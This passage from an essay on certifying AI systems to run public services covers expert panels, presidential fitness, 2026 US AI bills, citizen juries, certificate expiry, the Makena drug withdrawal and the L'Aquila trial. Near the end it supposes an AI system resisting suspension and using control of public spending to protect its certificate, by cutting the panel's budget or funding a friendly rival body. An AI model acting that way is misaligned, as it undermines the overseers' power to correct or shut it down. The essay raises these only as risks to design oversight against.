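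A legislature could therefore let the minister reject a certificate but never grant one, and let her dismiss a member only for misconduct or a similar cause. Two points in the ruling suggest that American courts might accept this. The Court noted that it had already classed patent judges as inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, even though they could be removed only for cause. It also said that members of the task force are still inferior officers although the secretary can't compel them to award an A or a B. But no court has ruled on a panel that combines both limits, and judges who want the president to control the executive branch might well object.

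The other route is for the president to nominate the members and the Senate to confirm them. This would give them a standing independent of any department, but senators would question candidates about how they were likely to vote, and a hostile Senate could leave the seats empty. Countries without such a clause in their constitutions have more freedom. The British Parliament, for instance, could pass a single act making the benefits panel's refusals binding on the minister and protecting its members from dismissal, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

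Independence from ministers also has a drawback. If an independent panel is wrong, voters can't punish its members, and the minister can truthfully say it wasn't her decision. That is easier to accept when the panel can only reject a system than when it can put one in office against an elected government's wishes.

### Doctors and the president

American doctors and politicians have argued for decades about whether experts should judge a leader's fitness. President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and remained in office for 17 more months, while his wife and his doctor, Cary Grayson, hid how ill he was. Grayson refused to certify that Wilson was disabled.

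Under the 25th Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1967, the vice president takes over if he or she and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job. The amendment also allows "such other body as Congress may by law provide" to take the cabinet's place. If the president disputes the declaration and the vice president and the cabinet or other body repeat it, Congress decides. Keeping the president from resuming power requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

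Congress has never created the other body. The main argument for filling it with doctors is that the people who now have to act are badly placed to do so. Cabinet members owe their jobs to the president, and most know nothing about medicine. The White House physician knows the president's health well but also works for him. When Ronald Reagan was in surgery after being shot in 1981, aides drafted papers to transfer power, but nobody signed them. Slow mental decline is even harder to deal with, because colleagues get used to it and a president may not notice it in himself.

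Writing in a medical journal in 1994, former president Jimmy Carter called for a better way to decide such cases, with a role for independent doctors. The neurosurgeon Bert Park wanted a standing panel of physicians. A working group of about 50 doctors, lawyers, historians and former officials then studied the question for two years.

The working group rejected a standing panel. It concluded that doctors should judge whether a president is medically impaired, and that constitutional officials should decide whether he is unable to do his job. An impaired president may still govern well, as Franklin Roosevelt did from a wheelchair. Mild confusion might matter little in a quiet month but a great deal in a nuclear crisis.

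Opponents of a panel also had practical worries. Its members might disagree in public, perhaps along party lines, and leave the country unsure who was in charge. A president who knew that a panel would examine him might hide symptoms from his own doctor, and news of an examination could weaken him at home and abroad. The panel might also be too slow in an emergency. The group preferred to strengthen the role of the White House physician, who could call in the best specialists when needed.

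This made sense for sudden illness, where the facts are usually plain. It was less convincing for a physician with Grayson's loyalties, since a doctor who wants to protect the president won't call in specialists who might expose him.

Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, has tried to set up the other body by law. His 2017 bill proposed a commission of 11 members, and his 2020 bill proposed one of 17. The leaders of both parties in Congress would choose the members from among physicians, psychiatrists and former senior officials. The commission would examine the president only if Congress asked it to, and it could take into account a president's refusal to be examined. Neither bill passed. By mixing doctors with former officials, Raskin in effect accepted the working group's view that the question is only partly medical. But the same body would answer both the medical and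 non-medical parts, so the public might not be able to tell which part of its verdict was a diagnosis.

Even under Raskin's bills, the experts could not have removed a president on their own. The vice president would have had to agree, and Congress would have had the final say in a dispute. All these proposals also assume that voters have already chosen the president. The doctors would look for a reason to interrupt his authority. Finding him healthy would not add to that authority, because good health doesn't give anyone a claim to the presidency.

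An AI system would come to the panel with no such authority, so it should be kept out of office if the evidence about it is unclear, whereas an elected president stays in office in that case. The working group's division of labour applies to AI much better than this presumption in the president's favour does. A panel could report how the system behaves and how likely it is to fail, and people with constitutional authority could decide whether that makes it unfit for the office.

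### The American proposals of 2026

American lawmakers have so far focused on whether companies may release powerful AI models. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

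The three bills differ in how much a company would have to do beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to a binding certificate. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

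The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until the end of the year to do both, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor paid by the company has much the same conflict of interest as a panelist with a research contract.

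None of these measures would give a scientific panel the power to put an AI system in public office, and none mentions such a decision. If Congress later created a certificate of fitness to govern and had experts in the Commerce Department issue it, *Braidwood* suggests that the commerce secretary could dismiss those experts unless the law clearly said otherwise.

### A jury of citizens

In Zeynep Pamuk's version of the science court, experts on opposing sides would argue their cases in public and question each other before a jury of citizens chosen by lot. The jury would decide what should be done as well as what the science shows.

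For the benefits system, the jury could sit between the panel and Parliament. The panel would report its probability, its test results and any dissents. Panel members who trusted the system and members who didn't would then defend their figures before the jurors, who would also hear from the developer, the sceptics paid to argue against certification and some claimants. The jury would recommend whether to appoint the system, and Parliament would vote.

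Jurors could also help decide how much worse it is to certify an unfit system than to refuse a fit one, which is the number politicians are most reluctant to choose. Parliament's ratio of nine to one sets the threshold at 0.90, so a system with a 0.93 probability of being fit passes. If the jurors, after hearing from people who have lost their benefits by mistake, prefer 20 to one, the threshold rises to about 0.95 and the same system fails. They should settle the ratio before they hear the panel's probability. Otherwise those who like the system will be tempted to pick a ratio that lets it through.

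The obvious objection is that jurors don't understand machine learning and may side with the most fluent speaker. Cross-examination helps only partly. A confident engineer may leave a good impression even after a sceptic has caught her in a mistake, and jurors, like any novices, have trouble telling which expert to believe. They are better able to judge questions such as whether a 5% error rate for people with a mental illness is tolerable, where an engineer knows no more than they do.

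A larger jury is also more likely to reflect what the public would decide after hearing the evidence. Suppose that 40% of an informed public would support the appointment. A random jury of 15 would have about a 21% chance of producing a majority in favour, compared with about 2% for a jury of 99. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018, had 99 ordinary members and a judge as chair. After hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, it recommended allowing abortion, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

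The Irish assembly had no power to change the law. Its recommendation mattered because a parliamentary committee took it up, the government called a referendum, and voters could follow the arguments its members had heard. A jury on the benefits system would need the same arrangements, including broadcast hearings and a deadline for Parliament to respond. Someone other than the minister would also have to choose the witnesses, since a jury that heard only from the system's supporters would probably side with them.

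## Renewal, withdrawal and responsibility for mistakes

If Parliament took a jury's advice and appointed the benefits system, the certificate would soon start to go out of date. The panel would have tested version 3. A year later the agency might be running version 5, which can read claimants' bank records, and claimants might have learned from each other how to write to it.

The system's decisions would also change the conditions under which the panel had tested it. If it refused most people who had no letter from a specialist, others without a specialist might stop appealing. Its measured error rate would then fall, because the people it treated worst would no longer appear in the figures. After a few years, the system would have decided most of the appeals on file, and training the next version on them would reproduce the old version's mistakes.

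### Slow panels and fast releases

The IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between, but Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny. AI companies release models much faster. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship models from seven large developers and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. At that rate, about 45 new models would appear between UN reports, and about 300 during an IPCC cycle.

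A certifier only has to keep up with one system, but even a single developer can release new models quickly. Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Customers also switch quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from the web-hosting company Vercel. If a model's use halves every six weeks, about 0.25% of it is left after a year.

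If the agency refused all updates and kept version 3, it would miss repairs as well as improvements, while people trying to cheat the system would have newer AI to help them. It would be better to make small updates easy to check. The panel could give the old and new versions the same 2,000 unseen appeals. If the two versions reach the same decision on 1,960, judges need to examine only the other 40, because only those cases can make the error rates differ, and by at most two percentage points. The panel would still have to repeat the suspension tests in full, since an update that barely changes the decisions could change how the system responds to being switched off.

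### A certificate with an end date

The certificate should name the exact version of the system it covers, including the underlying model, its instructions and the records it can consult. It should also list the permitted tasks. If the agency started using the system for housing benefit, the certificate would not cover that work.

The expiry date depends on how quickly the panel's confidence should fade. Suppose the panel is 95% sure that the system is fit today, and thinks there is a 1% chance each month that some unnoticed change will make a fit system unfit. The probability that the system is still fit after t months is

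0.95 × 0.99ᵗ

The probability is about 0.903 after five months, 0.894 after six and 0.84 after a year. Parliament's threshold is 0.90, so the panel would have to refuse a one-year certificate, but it could certify the system for five months and then test it again.

The agency should also have to report certain incidents within a day or two, such as a resisted suspension or a group of wrong decisions with the same cause. Some events should suspend the certificate automatically. For example, judges might recheck a random 200 appeals each week, and the system would stop if they found 12 or more wrongful refusals. A system at its 3% limit would average six wrongful refusals per weekly sample, and chance alone would stop it about once a year. If its rate jumped to 8%, the rule would have an 88% chance of stopping it in the first week.

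### Twelve years of Makena

Without an automatic rule, withdrawal can take years even for a drug. In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA used accelerated approval, as it later did for aducanumab. A trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks but had not shown that fewer babies died or fell ill, so the FDA required a second trial. That trial was almost four times as large, and its 2019 results showed no significant benefit on either measure.

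The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later, but it did not take place until October 2022. According to *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), the company agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, but said the trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It wanted to keep selling the drug to a higher-risk group while it ran another trial. The advisory committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during such a trial.

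The FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, the companies had withdrawn their drugs themselves once they knew the agency was going to force them to.

Withdrawing Makena took two and a half years from the proposal, although the law gave the FDA an expedited procedure for such drugs. Makena stayed on sale throughout, so the company had little reason to hurry. One committee member abstained on whether the drug worked, because the trials had not shown that it was ineffective. In a withdrawal, that kind of doubt helps the company. If the approval had carried an expiry date, the company would have had to produce good evidence by then or stop selling the drug.

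The FDA did take one precaution when its acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside from the case because she had been involved in it earlier. A certifying panel should likewise have new members decide whether to withdraw a certificate, because the panelists who granted it would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it.

Governments can act much faster when few people depend on a product. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the United States placed the AI model Claude Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026, three days after its release, and users lost access to it. A model that ran a public service would be much harder to withdraw after five years in use.

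### Removing a system that governs

An agency can't stop using the system that decides its benefits appeals unless somebody else can decide them. Suppose 500 officials used to decide 100,000 appeals a year, and 15% of them leave each year without being replaced. After five years about 222 remain, enough to decide about 44,000 appeals a year. Suspending the system would then leave about 56,000 people a year without a decision, and many of the remaining officials would be badly out of practice.

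This dependence also lowers the standard for renewal. Parliament chose its ratio of nine to one when refusal meant that officials carried on as before. If the loss of staff makes refusal three times as harmful, the ratio falls to three to one and the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75. A panel that applied the formula correctly would then renew a system it would have rejected five years earlier.

Parliament could limit this problem by always assigning a random fifth of appeals to officials. That would mean paying about 100 officials, but they would keep their skills and could train others in an emergency. The panel could also continually compare their decisions with the system's.

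The panel's evidence needs protection too. If the system keeps the case files and writes the reasons for its decisions, reviewers may see only its own account of what happened. Even a system that isn't deceptive can't report mistakes that it doesn't recognise. The judges should therefore draw their weekly sample from the incoming post before the system reads it.

A system in charge of public spending could use that power to protect its certificate. It might cut the panel's budget, delay the contract for the evaluators' computers or fund a rival body that praised its work. Each of these could look like an ordinary budget decision. Parliament would have to keep the panel's money and appointments outside the system's control, and give somebody else the means to shut the system down when its certificate expired. Officials might keep following the system's instructions after that date if they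 had no other way to pay salaries.

### The L'Aquila trial

If a certified system turned out to be unfit, the people it had harmed would want to know who was to blame. Italian courts had to decide a similar question after an earthquake in the city of L'Aquila. In March 2009, after months of small tremors in the area, a technician was publicly predicting a large earthquake. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection service, arranged for leading scientists to meet in the city. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reports that he described the meeting in a phone call as a "media move" to reassure people.

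The scientists met for an hour on 31 March. They concluded that small tremors are not a sign that a large earthquake is coming, that nobody can reliably predict one, and that stronger buildings and better preparation are the only defence. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, said in a television interview that the tremors were releasing energy and that this was favourable, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested a glass of wine. According to *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019), he had recorded the interview before the meeting, but viewers saw it afterwards and were not told this. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

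In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He found that they had assessed the risk superficially and helped spread false reassurance. He held that this reassurance had led 29 of the victims to stay indoors, when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor. Eos stresses that prosecutors had not accused the defendants of failing to predict the earthquake.

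*Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) explains why appeal judges acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. The judges accepted that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but held De Bernardinis alone responsible for it and reduced his sentence to two years. They thought the law on the scientists' duties was too vague to convict anyone, so they asked whether the scientists had followed the science of the time. Judging by that science, they saw no reason to think the tremors had made a large earthquake more likely. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia said the judges had got the science wrong, because such a cluster of tremors is an important warning sign even though 99 out of 100 are harmless.

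Italy's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November 2015. It held that the scientists only had to give the best available scientific advice, while the authorities were responsible for precautions and for informing the public.

Imperiale and Vanclay think the scientists escaped blame only because Italian law did not define a proper risk assessment. Di Bucci and colleagues, including Mauro Dolce, one of the acquitted scientists, blame politicians for never deciding how much earthquake risk was acceptable. Both criticisms support giving an AI panel a detailed mandate. Without one, the appeal court's standard would protect the panel's members from almost any claim, because a court could hardly find that they had departed from an agreed method for judging fitness to govern when researchers have none.

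### Punishing experts or protecting them

The convictions affected Italian officials long before the appeal. In January 2013, thousands of people in Tuscany were advised to sleep in cars or shelters because of an earthquake that never came. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, a spokesperson for the civil protection service says that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%. *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) reports that the share of false alarms among Italian flood and storm warnings had already risen from 37% to 65% between 2006 and 2009. Several researchers attribute the rise to fear of prosecution, though the figures alone can't prove it.

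A panelist who wanted to protect herself from blame would usually refuse certification. If she could go to prison for a false certification but never for a wrongful refusal, she would probably fear false certification more than Parliament intended. She might then vote against a system even though she thought its chance of being fit was above Parliament's threshold.

Fear may also keep good people off panels. *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition* (Battiston and Sitia, 2026) warns of this, using the example of Anthony Fauci, who advised the US government during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2026 a Senate committee voted to hold him in contempt of Congress after he refused to answer its questions, and its chairman referred the case to the Justice Department. Fauci has not been charged, and the referral concerns his refusal to answer rather than his advice. But scientists who watched the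 hearing may decide that advising a government is too risky.

Complete immunity has the opposite problem, because the minister could say she had relied on the experts, and the experts could say they had only applied Parliament's charge. A sensible law would punish panelists who lie, take bribes or hide their interests, but not those who make an honest mistake. It would then need other ways to make panelists careful and to compensate people harmed by their mistakes.

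### Reasons, records and compensation

A duty to give reasons is the least burdensome of these. The L'Aquila meeting was not recorded, and its minutes came out only after the earthquake. If the scientists had published their conclusions that evening, residents could have compared them with what De Bernardinis had said. An AI panel should publish its reasons with its verdict and correct any minister who misreports them. A carefully reasoned verdict can still be wrong, but outsiders can find the mistake if the reasons are published.

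A published record gives members a personal reason to be accurate. Each would state a probability p that the system will stay within its limits for a year. At the end of the year she would receive a penalty of (1 − p)² if it did, or p² if it did not. If she really believes that the probability is q, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. She does best by being honest, and excessive caution raises her penalty as much as excessive confidence. However, a refused system never takes office, so a nervous member could avoid a score by helping to refuse it. The agency could prevent this by running refused systems in secret for a year, as in the first stage of the trial. Even then, a record of only three or four systems would show little about a member.

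Neither method helps a claimant who has lost her income. The law could help her by making the agency pay everyone the system wrongly refused, even if nobody had been careless. With 100,000 appeals a year and a 3% rate of wrongful refusals, paying each person £1,000 on top of the benefit owed would cost £3 million a year. This would place liability on the body that can monitor the system every day and switch it off, much as the Italian courts held the authorities responsible for what they told the public. The agency could recover some of the money from the developer if its contract allowed.

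Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, and the minister who appointed the system might have left office by then. The agency would have a reason to hide mistakes, so claimants would still need the judges' independent checks. Above all, compensation works only while courts can order a government to pay and the government obeys. An AI that controlled public spending and that nobody could remove would also control whether the people it had harmed got their money.
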